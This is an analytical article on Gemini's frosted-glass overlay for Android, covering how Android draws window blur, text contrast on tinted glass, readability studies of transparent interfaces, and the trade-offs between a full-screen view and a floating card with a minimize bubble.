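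Android 12 also added a separate effect that blurs the contents of an app's own window, as described in Styling Android's *Blur / RenderEffect*. An app can use it to blur its own photos or buttons, for example, but not an email shown in another app.

An app can't blur another app's window by itself because it has no access to that window's image. Kim explains in *Blurring an Android View Across Multiple Windows* that each app draws its own window in its own process, and that Android keeps these processes apart for security. Only the compositor, a part of Android called SurfaceFlinger, has all the windows, which it combines into the final image. Kim built a blur for Android 9 in which the compositor sent a blurred picture back to the app, which showed it one frame late. In Android 12, the compositor draws the blurred picture underneath the app's window, so the app only has to request the blur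 and leave its own window partly transparent.

Asking for a blur could still leak a little information. Mouri (2025) warned in *Don't blur too many layers*, a change to Android's code, that an app could request many blurs, time how long the phone took to draw them, and use the timings to steal pixels from other windows. Android now draws only the ten blurs nearest the front of a display and ignores the rest. This limit would not affect an assistant that needs one or two.

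The developer sets the strength of the blur with a radius in pixels. The Android Open Source Project suggests 20 for blur behind and 80 for a good frosted glass effect, and advises against going above 150 because performance suffers. It also recommends adding a translucent colour to make the text in front easier to read. The grey tint in the example at the start of this section comes from the project's sample code.

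The radius is not the same as the spread in the Gaussian formula. In Android Open Source Project's *Add a GaussianBlurFilter to SkiaRE using Skia blur*, the code multiplies the radius by about 0.577 to get the spread. A radius of 20 therefore means a spread of about 12 pixels, close to the worked example, and the suggested 80 means about 46. The stronger setting changes the picture a lot:

| Pattern behind the glass | Repeats every | Contrast left, spread of 10 | Contrast left, spread of 46 |
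|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes of small letters | 20 pixels | 0.7% | practically none |
| Lines of text | 60 pixels | 58% | under 0.01% |
| App icons on a home screen | 200 pixels | 95% | 35% |
| Top and bottom of a page | 1,000 pixels | over 99% | 96% |

At a spread of 46, the grey bands are gone too, and the icons are soft blobs. Božović described the August effect as pronounced, which would fit a blur nearer this end of the range, but that description isn't enough to determine the radius.

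### How Android makes it cheaper

Calculating a Gaussian blur directly from its formula takes a lot of computation. With a spread of 46 pixels, the weights matter out to about 140 pixels in every direction, so the phone would have to read a square of around 78,000 pixels for each pixel of the result.

A Gaussian blur can be run once along the rows and once along the columns with exactly the same result as a single two-dimensional pass, according to Intel's guide to fast blurs for programmers. This cuts the 78,000 readings per pixel to about 560, which is still a lot for a phone that may redraw its screen 60 or 120 times a second.

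The other ways to reduce the work make the blur less accurate. One is to shrink the picture before blurring it. At a quarter of the width and height, the picture has a sixteenth of the pixels, and the blur would remove the lost fine detail anyway. A weak blur doesn't hide the loss, so below a radius of 10 Android's filter mixes some of the original picture back in. This matters when a blur fades in, because the radius starts near zero.

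Another method, which Masaki Kawase presented for video games in 2003, is to replace one big blur with several small ones. Each pass averages a few points around every pixel in the previous pass's result, and the small blurs add up to something close to a Gaussian. Android's engineers tried both methods and concluded that Kawase "has similar visuals and better performance", according to *Have a single blur implementation*, a copy of the code change in OmniROM, a volunteer-run version of Android. They later put a true Gaussian back in the code as a standard for accuracy, and noted that it ran significantly slower.

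OmniROM's *Add Kawase blur with dual filtering* describes a newer filter that shrinks the picture further between passes and then enlarges it again. It reports that this filter is smoother than the older Kawase filter at radii from 50 to 200 and runs at a similar speed. A 2025 revision, in a copy of Android's code kept by the e Foundation, takes four or five readings per pixel when shrinking the picture and eight when enlarging it, mostly on very small pictures. Before Android stretches the finished blur back to full size, a radius of 80 takes roughly one reading for every pixel on the screen, compared with 78,000.

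Phone makers can write their own version of the part of Android that draws the blur, so the same blur radius may look slightly different on a Samsung phone and a Pixel.

### The cost of a full screen

The filter sizes its working images in proportion to the rectangle it blurs, so the work grows with the area. On a display of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, a card of 1,000 by 200 covers about a thirteenth of the screen, so frosting the whole screen means processing about 13 times as many pixels as frosting only the area behind the card. The time probably grows by less than that, because each pass takes some fixed amount of time whatever the image size.

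The old Gemini card was a solid colour, so it needed no blur. Behind a full-screen view, moving content takes more processing to blur than still content, because a playing video would need blurring again with every new frame, while an email that isn't changing could need it only once.

There don't seem to be any published measurements of how long Gemini's frosted glass takes to draw or how much battery it uses. The nearest figures are Intel's, from old hardware. On a powerful desktop graphics card, a very large Gaussian blur of a 2,560 by 1,600 picture took about 3 milliseconds at full size, 0.5 at half the width and height, and 0.17 at a quarter. The savings were proportionally similar on a Nexus 7 tablet with a much smaller workload. Across the devices tested, Kawase's method took between a third and two thirds as long as the Gaussian.

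A phone that redraws 120 times a second has about 8 milliseconds to draw each frame, including everything besides the blur. These results don't provide a figure for a 2026 phone, but they make it plausible that a recent flagship can blur its whole screen without stuttering. But the Android Open Source Project warns that the extra load can make lower-end devices drop frames, and tells manufacturers to enable window blur only on models they have tested.

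### When Android switches blur off

Window blur can also stop on a phone that supports it. Android Authority confirmed on its own devices that Battery Saver turns off background blur, because the graphics processor uses extra power to produce it. Android may also suspend blur while certain kinds of video play.

Users can turn the blur off. Google promised a setting for this in 2025 after some people complained about the look, and that September Android Authority found a "reduce blur effects" switch in the accessibility options of a test build. The switch appeared to disable background blur everywhere, including the notification panel, lock screen and app drawer. An older switch did the same thing, but Google had hidden it in the developer menu.

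If the blur is turned off and the window stays see-through, the app's text appears directly over the sharp text below. Android can notify an app when blur goes on or off, and the documentation calls for a second, more opaque background for when it is off. In the sample code, the tint then goes from two thirds opaque to completely solid, and the dimming of the rest of the screen rises from 10% to 40%. A full-screen assistant built this way would show a plain coloured page in Battery Saver, completely hiding the email behind it.

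### Frosted glass in Android itself

While Google was redesigning Gemini, it was also adding blur to Android's own menus. Android 16's first quarterly update had already blurred the background of notifications and Quick Settings. On 14 May 2026, five days before Google announced Neural Expressive, a test build called Canary 2605 extended the blur much further. Android Authority's *Google's May Android Canary update is all about that blur* (2026) reported that the build was available for the Pixel 6 and later, and that installing it required wiping the phone.

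The Canary 2605 build put frosted glass behind the volume controls, the power menu and the menus opened by holding a finger on the home screen, according to Mohammed in *Android Canary 2605 Update Is Rolling out to Pixels*. The wallpaper or open app showed through as soft shapes. Google soon moved the effect into a more widely available test version. That version tinted the glass with colours from the user's theme, according to Li in *Android 17 QPR1 Beta 3*. June's Canary build added blur to the fingerprint icon and the buttons at the bottom of the lock screen.

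Google has given two slightly conflicting reasons for the blur. It said that the subtle blur in Android 16 adds depth and helps people "stay aware of the apps" in the background. Mindy Brooks of Google, quoted by Android Authority, said that the aim was to focus the user's attention and minimize distraction. A light blur behind a volume slider can help a little with both awareness and focus, but a heavy blur over the whole screen mostly helps with focus.

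The system menus come with Android itself, while Gemini's August overlay comes with the Google app, though the two look related. In an early report on the Android 17 design, *Google adding blur to Android 17's system UI on Pixel*, Li noted that blur wasn't then part of the design rules Google gives to apps, and that it was unclear whether apps would adopt it.

### Whose blur does Gemini use?

No available source shows whether Gemini's frosted glass uses Android's window blur or an effect of its own. *Gemini dobio novi „blur“ interfejs koji stiže na Android telefone* describes only how it looks, and Gangwar's report on the October bar doesn't explain the method either. The bar in the July teardown doesn't show which is used, since an app can draw soft edges on its own shapes without blurring anything behind them.

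Android's window blur is the obvious candidate because it blurs whatever is behind an overlay and keeps up as that content moves. The main reason for doubt is that Samsung phones may not support it. In *Why does OneUI not support CrossWindowBlur?*, a thread on Samsung's developer forum, a programmer complained that even the Galaxy S24 Ultra didn't support window blur for apps. One of the phones with the August view was a Galaxy S26 Ultra. Samsung may have added support by then, but if it hadn't, Google must have made the glass some other way.

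Google could, for example, have Gemini blur the screenshot that Android gives the assistant when it opens and use it as a backdrop inside Gemini's own window. That would work on phones without window blur, and over a still page it would look much the same as window blur. But a video behind the glass would appear frozen even if it was still playing, and Gemini would have nothing to blur over a banking app that blocks screenshots.

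Anyone with the August view could test whether Android or Gemini produces the blur by opening Gemini over a playing video, first with Battery Saver off and then with it on. If the blurred background moved with the video and the effect disappeared in Battery Saver, that would strongly suggest Android's window blur. If the background was a still image that stayed blurred in Battery Saver, that would suggest Gemini draws the blur itself.

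## How readable text is on frosted glass

Gemini's text has to stand out against the blurred background, whether Android or Gemini draws the blur. If an email is behind the assistant, blurring hides its words but keeps its large light and dark areas. White text is hard to read over a light area, even a smooth one.

### Contrast ratio

Designers usually check text with the contrast ratio in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C. Although the consortium wrote the guidelines for websites, app designers use them too. The ratio is:

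(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour, and L2 is that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two identical colours have a contrast ratio of 1, and black on white has a ratio of 21. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5, usually written 4.5:1.

Luminance is not the same as the brightness value a phone stores for a pixel. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives it as 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B, so green counts for much more than blue. Each of the three comes from a stored value c, between 0 and 1, by this conversion (very dark values have a simpler one):

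((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

A grey with a stored value of 0.5 therefore has a luminance of only about 0.21.

Suppose Gemini showed white text over a white web page, with a black tint between them. At 40% opacity, the tint lowers the page's stored value from 1 to 0.6, a luminance of about 0.32. The contrast ratio is then 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8, which is below the required 4.5. At 60% opacity, the stored value is 0.4, the luminance is about 0.13 and the ratio is about 5.7, so the text passes. The tint has to be at least about 54% opaque for the text to pass.

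These are not measurements of Gemini, whose tint is unknown.

### Why one tint is hard to choose

Gemini can open over a white email, a black video player or any wallpaper, so its designers, unlike web designers, don't know what will be behind the text. A tint that makes text readable over one background may not work over another. The table gives the contrast ratio for a few combinations of tint and background, including the two-thirds-opaque grey tint from Android's sample code for window blur.

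| Page behind | Tint | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black, 40% | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| White | Black, 60% | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| White | Sample grey, 67% | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Black | Sample grey, 67% | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Black | Black, any opacity | 21 | 1 |

With the sample grey, neither text colour passes over both pages. Black text comes very close and would pass if the tint's opacity were raised to 69%. White text falls far short over the white page.

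Blur makes text easier to read over some backgrounds but not others. When white text sits over fine black and white stripes with a 40% black tint, its contrast ratio is only 2.8 wherever a letter crosses a white stripe. A heavy blur merges the stripes into a middle grey, which raises the ratio to about 8.5 everywhere. But blurring a blank white page doesn't change it, so the ratio stays at 2.8, and most emails are closer to a blank page than to stripes.

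One solution is to calculate the tint for each background. Siu, Echevarria and colleagues (2026), in *ColorA11Y*, describe a design tool from Adobe that does this. It examines the background within one pixel of the letters, finds the colour with the worst contrast, and solves for the opacity that brings that colour up to the target. For white text under a black tint, where b is the stored value of the lightest grey behind the letters, the answer is roughly:

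minimum opacity = 1 − 0.465 / b

A white page needs 54%, a light grey of 0.7 needs 34%, and anything darker than 0.465 needs no tint.

Gemini could do something similar with the screenshot Android gives it, but there is no report that it does. A single screenshot also wouldn't help if a video behind the overlay went from a night scene to a snowfield. A tint strong enough for the worst case is simpler, but it hides more of the background.

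### Experiments on see-through layers

A contrast ratio compares only two colours, but a real background has many. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Toronto studied how readable text is over such backgrounds. Menus and tool palettes were crowding computer screens at the time, and making them see-through looked like a way to save space. The researchers measured transparency rather than opacity, so a layer at 20% transparency is 80% opaque.

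*Transparent Layered User Interfaces* (Harrison, Ishii and colleagues, 1995) used the Stroop test, in which people name a colour while trying to ignore a word that may name a different one. Sixteen students saw a large word through a coloured rectangle. The word caused little or no interference at 5% transparency, but interference rose quickly as transparency increased and peaked at 50%. In a separate session, the students had to read the word and ignore the colour. They made errors in about 15% of trials at 5% transparency, but read every word easily from 20% upwards.

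With tint alone, a designer might need a layer about 95% opaque to stop background words from distracting people, which would leave little of the glass effect. The Stroop test is deliberately demanding, though, and people can probably handle a more transparent layer in ordinary tasks. Blur is another option, because the meaning of background words can't distract people who can't read them.

The second experiment was closer to everyday software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Transparent User Interface Tools and Information Content* (Harrison, Kurtenbach and Vicente, 1995), 14 students had to find an icon in a palette of 12, laid over pages of text, wire-frame drawings or solid pictures. In most cases they did about as well at 50% transparency as with an opaque palette, but at 90% the palette was practically unusable.

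The students slowed down with each increase in transparency when the icons were over text, but over solid pictures they were not measurably slower even at 75%. Of the trials they gave up on at 90%, only 2% had a solid picture behind the icons. Heavy blur turns a page of text into soft patches that look more like those pictures, so these results are probably the best experimental argument for frosted glass, even though the experiment didn't blur anything.

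The following year, *An Experimental Evaluation of Transparent Menu Usage* (Harrison and Vicente, 1996) tested a menu of words with 10 students. The letters stayed fully opaque and only the surface around them became see-through, as is normal for text on frosted glass. This kept the menu much more readable. The students gave up on only about 1% of trials, and nine in ten of those trials used a completely clear menu.

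The menu's letters were black, and two pictures with black parts caused 70% of the failures at full transparency, while pages of text caused 3%. Harrison and Vicente concluded that the most important problem was a background close in colour to the text. Blur removes detail but leaves colour, so the tint of frosted glass is at least as important as the blur.

They also tried giving each letter an outline of the opposite brightness. Menus with outlined letters worked about as well at 75% and 90% transparency as plain ones did at 50%, and the students never gave up on an outlined item. Several disliked the look, though, and would have preferred a less transparent menu.

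In all three experiments, small groups of students sat at desktop computers and looked at a word, an icon or a menu item. That task differs from reading a long answer from Gemini on a phone in sunlight.

Recent research is still thin. Siu and colleagues had 40 people who regularly make visual content rate a sentence on photographs, gradients and textures. The average scores for readability, out of 5, were:

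| Background | Solid plate behind text | Partly opaque layer | Plain black text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4.81 | 4.47 | 2.23 |
| Gradients | 4.89 | 4.82 | 4.89 |
| Textures | 4.67 | 4.27 | 1.62 |

On photographs, participants rated the partly opaque layer slightly less readable than the solid plate but more appealing, at 3.61 against 2.96. Some called the plate "invasive". A heavily blurred page is probably most like the gradients, where the layer did nearly as well as the plate. But these ratings are opinions about one short sentence, and the study didn't time anyone's reading or test blur.

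Other studies blur the thing people are trying to see. *Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks* (2026) covers pointing at things on a blurred display and suggests that poor vision can make an interface harder to operate as well as to read. *Age-related differences in the legibility of degraded text* found that older people could tolerate less blur in words than younger people. Gemini puts sharp text on a heavily blurred background, so neither result applies directly, and there doesn't seem to be a controlled study of that combination.

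### Liquid Glass and its critics

Most of the recent debate about see-through interfaces has focused on Liquid Glass, a style that Apple announced in June 2025 (Apple, 2025) and Gemini's iPhone app later imitated.

Apple told developers that its earlier materials scattered light, whereas Liquid Glass bends it as a clear object does, an effect Apple calls "lensing". Frosted glass also scatters light, so Gemini's August view, as described, is closer to Apple's older materials than to Liquid Glass, the material that caused the argument.

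Raluca Budiu of the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability firm, wrote the best-known critique of Apple's Liquid Glass interface in October 2025. anderegg.ca's *Nielsen Norman Group on iOS 26 usability* (2025) calls it "scathing". In the passages quoted in *Liquid Glass Is Cracked* (2025), Budiu objected to see-through controls on busy backgrounds and, above all, to text on top of text. Budiu also criticized the animations. Camera buttons jerked when tapped, tab bars wiggled, and a row of dots turned into the word "Search" after a few seconds.

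Jakob Nielsen, a veteran usability expert, told Fast Company Middle East that people with disabilities would probably turn the effect off. He expected worse problems for people with low vision or slight cognitive impairments who don't think of themselves as disabled. This seems right, so an option to turn the effect off can't fully make up for a default that is hard to read.

Apple has been moving away from clear glass ever since. It made notification backgrounds less transparent during beta testing, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. RTÉ added that the clear elements looked good on some of Apple's wallpapers but that many people found them unusable on others. An update two months after the September 2025 release let users turn the transparency off. Before that update, TidBITS's *How to Turn Liquid Glass into a Solid Interface* (2025) showed readers how existing settings changed the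 look. On a Mac with the default settings, pictures of wallpapers showed through the sidebar of the settings window.

iOS 27 replaced the on-off choice with a slider that runs from very clear to so frosted that it is practically opaque. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 fixes Liquid Glass, and not just with a slider* reports that Apple had also improved the blur. With the slider at its clearest, black text in the Messages app sat directly on top of other black text and was still perfectly readable, because Apple blurred the lower layer. This was one writer's impression after a few days with a beta version, but it is a direct example of blur fixing the problem Budiu complained about most.

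### Which objections apply to Gemini

A heavy blur makes any text behind Gemini's interface unreadable, so it doesn't interfere with Gemini's own text as it would through clear glass. The blur also removes most of the clutter in a busy background.

The complaint about wallpapers does apply here. Blurring can smooth out both a pale beach and a dark forest, but they can still need different tints to keep text readable. If Google chose a weak tint to keep the glass attractive, white text could be readable over one app and faint over the next.

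A full-screen blur leaves no sharp content next to Gemini's text, which should make the text easier to concentrate on. However, Gemini's answers can run to several paragraphs, while Apple's Liquid Glass is mostly used for buttons and bars with a word or two on each. Unless Google kept a solid panel behind the answers, people will read much more text on glass with Gemini than with Liquid Glass.

Blur also doesn't stop distracting movement. A video behind the glass could become drifting patches of light and dark, and Google has been adding moving colours and dots to Gemini. Budiu's criticism of movement for its own sake applies to those colours and dots whether the glass is clear or frosted.

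### Google's research on expressive design

Google has researched its recent designs extensively, but not Gemini's frosted glass interface. Google's *Better, Easier, Emotional UX* describes the research behind Material 3 Expressive, the design system for Android apps in general, which is separate from Gemini's Neural Expressive. Over three years, Google ran 46 studies with more than 18,000 participants, using surveys, focus groups, usability tests and eye tracking.

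People wearing eye-tracking glasses used 10 apps in both the old and new styles, in random order. They spotted important buttons up to four times faster in the new style, and people over 45, who normally take longer to find things on a screen, were as fast as younger people.

The "up to four times" figure is the best case. *Usability Hasn’t Peaked* (Sheehan, Gallardo and Wang, 2026), Google's academic paper on the subject, reports gains that are smaller but still large for a change of style. In its study of 48 people and 10 apps, participants looked at the right part of the screen 33% faster and finished tasks 20% faster.

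It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. Google's main example is an email app whose Send button became larger, moved from the top of the screen to just above the keyboard, and got a more noticeable colour. None of those changes involves glass, and any of them might have helped.

Google acknowledges some limits of its expressive designs. Up to 87% of people aged 18 to 24 preferred them, but "a strong minority" of users wanted something calmer. Participants thought a playlist with album covers scattered around the screen looked modern, but it was harder to use. Removing the text labels from email buttons also made an app worse.

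Google lists colour, shape, size, motion and containment (grouping things inside visible boundaries) as the basic parts of expressive design. Neither Google nor the abstract of the paper by Sheehan and colleagues mentions blur, so there is no sign that the research tested frosted glass. If anything, the findings on containment count against it, because a text box that blends into a blurred background is harder to pick out than one with a clear edge. That may be why Google shaded the edges of the box in October's overlay.

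### Settings for low vision and motion

Android has several settings that could make the overlay easier to use. People with low vision can enlarge the text, magnify part of the screen or turn on high-contrast text, which Android 16 replaced with outlined text. The outline works much like the one Harrison and Vicente tried in 1996. People who feel ill when things move on the screen can choose "Remove animations". The "reduce blur effects" switch would help people who find the glass distracting.

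It isn't known whether Gemini's August view follows any of these settings. Google's *Benefits of expressive design* tells developers to meet the standards for colour contrast and screen readers, and Google reports that its own designs often exceed them. But Google is describing the components of Material 3 Expressive, and an overlay made from them can still have text on a badly chosen background.

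Some settings are more likely to work than others. Android automatically applies larger and outlined text to most apps, as long as they draw text in the standard way. "Remove animations" stops Android's standard animations, but an app that draws its own moving effects has to check the setting itself, and Gemini may draw its drifting dots this way. The blur switch should work if Android produces the blur, but may not if Gemini draws its own.

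Anyone with the August view could check most of this in a few minutes by opening Gemini over a white page and then a black one, with each setting off and then on. They could also calculate the contrast ratio from the colours of the text and the glass in a screenshot.

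## Full screen or floating: the effect on the task underneath

Blur may make Gemini's answers easier to read, but many people open the assistant in the middle of another task, such as writing an email or using a map. The choice between a full-screen view and a floating card affects that task, but less than it appears to.

### Coverage, visibility and usability

An interface that opens over an app can cover it, hide it, or stop the user from touching it, and these are separate properties. A transparent layer over the whole screen would cover the app without hiding it. A small warning box that the user has to answer covers very little of the app but makes it unusable until they respond. Designers call this kind of interface modal, meaning that the user must close or minimize it before going back to the app.

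The old floating card also blocked the app underneath, even though it covered only part of the screen. Android Authority complained on 9 June, in *Gemini could soon get a lot better for multitaskers* (2026), that it "locks you into using the overlay until you're done". The app above the card looked usable, but tapping it ended the conversation instead of pressing a button in that app, according to Sharma and AssembleDebug, and the overlay started a new chat the next time it opened. Li wrote in *Gemini for Android using Bubbles to let you multitask & continue chats* that people had to open the full app to get the old chat back.

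| Interface | How much of the screen it covers | Is the app beneath visible? | Is the app beneath usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating card, before September 2026 | A strip near the bottom, and more once an answer appears | Yes, around the card | No |
| Frosted view | All of it | Only as blurred shapes | Almost certainly not |
| Minimized bubble | A small circle | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live pill | A compact panel, which shrinks to a circle | Yes | Yes |

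Touches almost certainly don't reach the app behind the glass. This is an inference, since no report addresses the question, but Android normally sends every touch inside the assistant's window to the assistant, and it would be odd to let people press buttons they can't read.

The Live pill dates from February 2026. Android Sage's *New Gemini Live UI Floating Interface Rolling Out Replaces Fullscreen Mode* (2026) describes a small panel with buttons for the microphone and for sharing the camera or screen. When the user moves to another app, the panel shrinks to a circle they can drag around. Live can shrink this far because the conversation is spoken, so the user doesn't have to look at the panel.

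The August redesign therefore meant that users could no longer see their app while Gemini was open. They already couldn't use the app during that time, so the change was a loss for someone who only wanted to glance at an email, but not for someone who wanted to scroll through it.

Google allowed one exception on the old overlay. Samat wrote in 2024 that people could generate an image in it and drag it into Gmail or Google Messages underneath. In the frosted view, they would have to drop the image onto a blurred email, if dragging works there at all.

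### The case for filling the screen

Google hasn't explained why it tried a full-screen view. The best argument for one probably goes like this:

1. Someone who calls the assistant wants its answer.
2. Sharp detail from the app is distracting while they read that answer.
3. Blur removes the detail but keeps enough colour and shape to remind them where they were.

If all of this is true, the assistant should fill the screen and blur whatever is behind it.

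People who hold down the power button often want an answer to help with what they were already doing. Google itself made this point in 2024, when it promised that answers would no longer fill the screen. Users would keep the context of the app, according to 9to5Google's *Google infusing AI into Android with Gemini app and on-device Nano* (2024), and Google gave the example of finding information from a YouTube video while watching it.

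Google still uses this argument for computers. In January 2026 it said that Gemini's side panel in Chrome "cuts down on context switching", and in April it said much the same about its Mac app, which opens alongside other programs. A phone has far less room to show two things side by side, which is a decent reason to treat it differently.

How much a full-screen interface interferes with the task underneath depends largely on what people ask. Someone replying to an email doesn't need to see it while asking about tomorrow's weather, but does while asking for help with the reply. Google hasn't published how many questions are about what's on the screen, so it's difficult to say which design would suit more of them.

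The Toronto experiments lend some support to the claim about distraction, since people found icons more slowly when text showed through the palette. But the floating card was solid, so the sharp text was above Gemini's answer, not behind it. That is much less of a problem, as people read newspaper columns next to other columns without much trouble.

The same detail can also be useful. *ScreenTrack* (2020), a paper on a tool for finding old documents through pictures of the screen, cites a finding by Iqbal and Horvitz that windows left uncovered remind people to return to a suspended task. A half-written email above the card may both distract the user from Gemini's answer and remind them to finish the email.

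The weakest part of the argument is the claim that blur preserves the user's sense of place. A light blur might, but a heavy one would make an email and a news article both look like pale rectangles. A map or a photograph would be easier to recognise from its patches of colour.

Even then, the colours only show people which app they were using, and they can probably remember that because they left it a few seconds ago. They may forget which paragraph they had reached or which of three cafés they preferred, and a heavy blur hides the details that would remind them. The page becomes sharp again when they close the overlay.

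The frosted view compares better with the full Gemini app, which hides everything, than with the card. If Google would otherwise have sent people to the full app for every answer, frosted glass is an improvement.

### Three everyday tasks

Suppose someone wants to ask Gemini when a parcel will arrive, and the tracking number is in a text message. With the card, they can read the number off the message while they type, as long as the keyboard doesn't cover it. With the frosted view, they have to memorise the number first, and it can be 18 characters long.

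Neither the full-screen nor the floating design lets users press and hold a number in the app underneath to copy it, because Gemini's window receives the touch. They can copy the number before opening Gemini, or attach the screen to their question so that Gemini can read it. The two designs work equally well for anyone who does either.

Asking about a map is harder with the frosted view. Suppose someone looking at cafés on a map asks which one closes last, and Gemini names one on Mill Street. With the card, they can see that Mill Street is across the river, unless the answer panel covers that part of the map. The frosted view may still show the river as a blue blur, but it hides the street names and pins, so they have to remember the café's name, close the overlay and look for it.

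Users can't zoom in on the map with either design. Split screen would be best for this. Samat said in 2024 that owners of Samsung's folding Galaxy Z Fold6 could use Gemini that way. On an ordinary phone, each half would be rather cramped.

Full screen is better for a long answer because the reader can see more of it at once. In a hypothetical example, a 300-word answer with eight words to a line takes about 38 lines. If each line takes up 60 pixels, a full-screen view with 2,000 pixels free for text shows 33 lines at once. A panel half that height shows 16, so the reader has to scroll more and can't easily look back at the beginning. Full screen loses this advantage if the August view kept its answers in a panel.

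Users of the card could move the conversation to the full app whenever an answer needed more room. None of the August reports mentions a way to shrink the frosted view back to a card, and this seems to me the best reason to prefer the card as the default.

### What research on interruptions adds

No published experiment seems to have tested an assistant that blurs the app underneath. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on a display for spoken conversations on the move, reports finding no research on how people resume a conversation with a voice agent or how a display affects this. The closest evidence comes from older research on interruptions, much of it on desktop computers.

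According to a common theory called memory for goals, a suspended goal fades while a person attends to something else. They have to recall it when they return, and cues such as a visible email help them do so faster. Iqbal and Horvitz's finding probably matters less on a phone, because closing Gemini brings the email back at once, whereas a covered window on a desktop can stay out of sight for hours.

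The type of interruption also matters. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes 1989 experiments in which Gillie and Broadbent varied an interruption's length, its similarity to the main task and the work needed to deal with it. People found interruptions distracting when they were complex or similar to the main task, but length alone did not make them disruptive. In a later study, Bailey and colleagues used a news report or an investment decision to interrupt people about halfway through six kinds of web task, such as adding numbers or understanding a text. A follow-up found that the disruption people felt depended on their mental load when the interruption came.

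*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites a laboratory study with a similar result, in which interruptions caused more errors and slowed the main task only if the interrupting task was complex enough. On this evidence, asking for the weather while writing an email does little harm, whatever the overlay looks like. Reading a long answer about insurance while writing to an insurer could do more, because the answer is complex and similar to the email. But people feel less disrupted by an interruption that is highly relevant to their task, and an answer they asked for is usually relevant.

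The evidence on the length of interruptions is mixed. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) cites research showing that people take longer to recover their train of thought after a longer pause, which seems to contradict Gillie and Broadbent. But that paper is about software projects and measures pauses in days. Most people finish with Gemini in a minute or two, so length probably matters little here.

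The closest comparison on phones is the incoming call. In *Interrupted by a phone call*, Böhmer, Lander and colleagues (2014) objected that smartphones announced calls with an abrupt full-screen alert, which forced people to stop what they were doing and accept or decline, and they explored less disruptive designs. The objection to filling the screen also applies to Gemini, although people open Gemini themselves rather than being interrupted by it.

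*Mitigating the Effects of Reading Interruptions by Providing Reviews and Previews* (2021) uses a distinction by Leiva and colleagues between intended interruptions, such as switching apps, and unintended ones, such as calls. The type generally determines how long the interruption lasts and how much effort it takes to resume. According to *Souffleur*, people also resume faster if they are warned and rehearse their goal before the interruption. Someone about to hold down the power button can finish a sentence first, so studies of calls and alerts probably overstate the harm of a full-screen assistant.

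Some of these studies are also small. *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications* (2014) cites a study of 11 information workers by Czerwinski and colleagues, who concluded that people find it difficult to return to a task after an interruption.

Researchers have tried more direct ways to help readers resume than leaving the page visible. The SwitchBack app uses the phone's front camera to track a person's reading and highlights where they stopped. The 2021 study tested short summaries of the text, shown before or after the interruption. A returning reader would learn far more from either than from a blurred shape.

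### Google's minimize button and bubbles

Google has also been working on a way to move Gemini aside while it prepares an answer. Android Authority's *Gemini will let you keep working in other apps* (24 December 2025) described the first version, based on a teardown. The overlay collapsed into a floating button, and Gemini notified the user when the answer was ready. That version had no visible control for minimizing and worked only while Gemini was processing a request. The teardown of 9 June 2026 showed a "Minimize Gemini" button that stayed available throughout the conversation.

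About a week later, Li had a single report of the bubble appearing outside a teardown, on a phone running a beta version of Android 17. Tapping outside an answer shrank Gemini to a bubble with its spark logo, and tapping the bubble brought the conversation back. This fixed the old card's worst problem, but Sharma and AssembleDebug noted that people with the stable version of Android 17 didn't have it yet.

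On 1 September, Gangwar described an automatic minimizing feature in the code of version 17.54.10 of the Google app. The overlay would shrink as soon as the user asked something. This would help people who never notice the button, but it could be irritating for quick questions because the overlay would shrink and grow again within a couple of seconds. There is no report of its release.

Gangwar also doubted that Google would ever release the minimize button, but it did so three days later. McNeal saw only a few reports and thought the release was gradual, but Li wrote the same day in *Gemini overlay gets bubble minimization and multitasking on Android* that it was "widely rolling out". By 8 September, Tom's Guide had published instructions for using it in *Gemini just got a 'floating bubble' multitasking upgrade*.

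In the released version, the minimize button appears above the overlay once the user has sent a question, and moves to the top right of the answer when it arrives. TuttoAndroid's *L’overlay di Gemini diventa amico del multitasking con una novità in rollout* (2026) describes what happens when the user shrinks the overlay to a bubble. The lower part of the bubble fills with colour while Gemini works, and a message appears when the answer is ready. When the user opens the answer, a Close button has replaced the minimize button because Gemini treats the session as finished, but the user can still ask something else. The user can remove the bubble by dragging it to an "x" at the bottom of the screen.

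Li found that the bubble can sit in only six positions, and that a bug seemed to send it back to the bottom-right corner every time. Once an answer has loaded, tapping outside it brings back the bubble instead of ending the chat, but the back gesture still closes everything.

The minimize button helps a lot with the map question. The user can ask about the cafés, minimize Gemini, zoom in on the map and tap the bubble for the answer, but they still can't see the whole answer and a usable map together. The button helps less with the tracking number, because it appears only after the first question, and the user needs to see the number while typing that question.

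The button also weakens the case against a full-screen view. If people can put Gemini away with one tap and bring it back with another, how much of the screen it covers matters less.

In *Gemini overlay crowding your phone screen?*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (15 September 2026) reported a gesture from version 17.58.13 that they had found only in code. Swiping left or right on the overlay shrank it to a bubble. They thought this was much more convenient than pulling down the overlay's handle, but said that swiping on Android's navigation bar was easier than either.

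The latest discovery, also only in code, is a "Chat bubbles" setting in version 17.80.13. Gemini already sends a notification when it finishes answering a complex question. With the setting on, the answer would arrive in a bubble that opens into a floating window, according to Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini could soon deliver responses through floating chat bubbles on Android*. Users could read the answer, ask follow-up questions and attach files in that window. They could also choose which conversations appear this way. Android 17 already lets people manually put the whole Gemini app in a bubble.

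Ubergizmo's December report of a new "floating conversation mode" probably describes this setting. If so, the report is weaker evidence about the August view than it appears, because a floating window would be new compared with the full Gemini app, regardless of the overlay's size.
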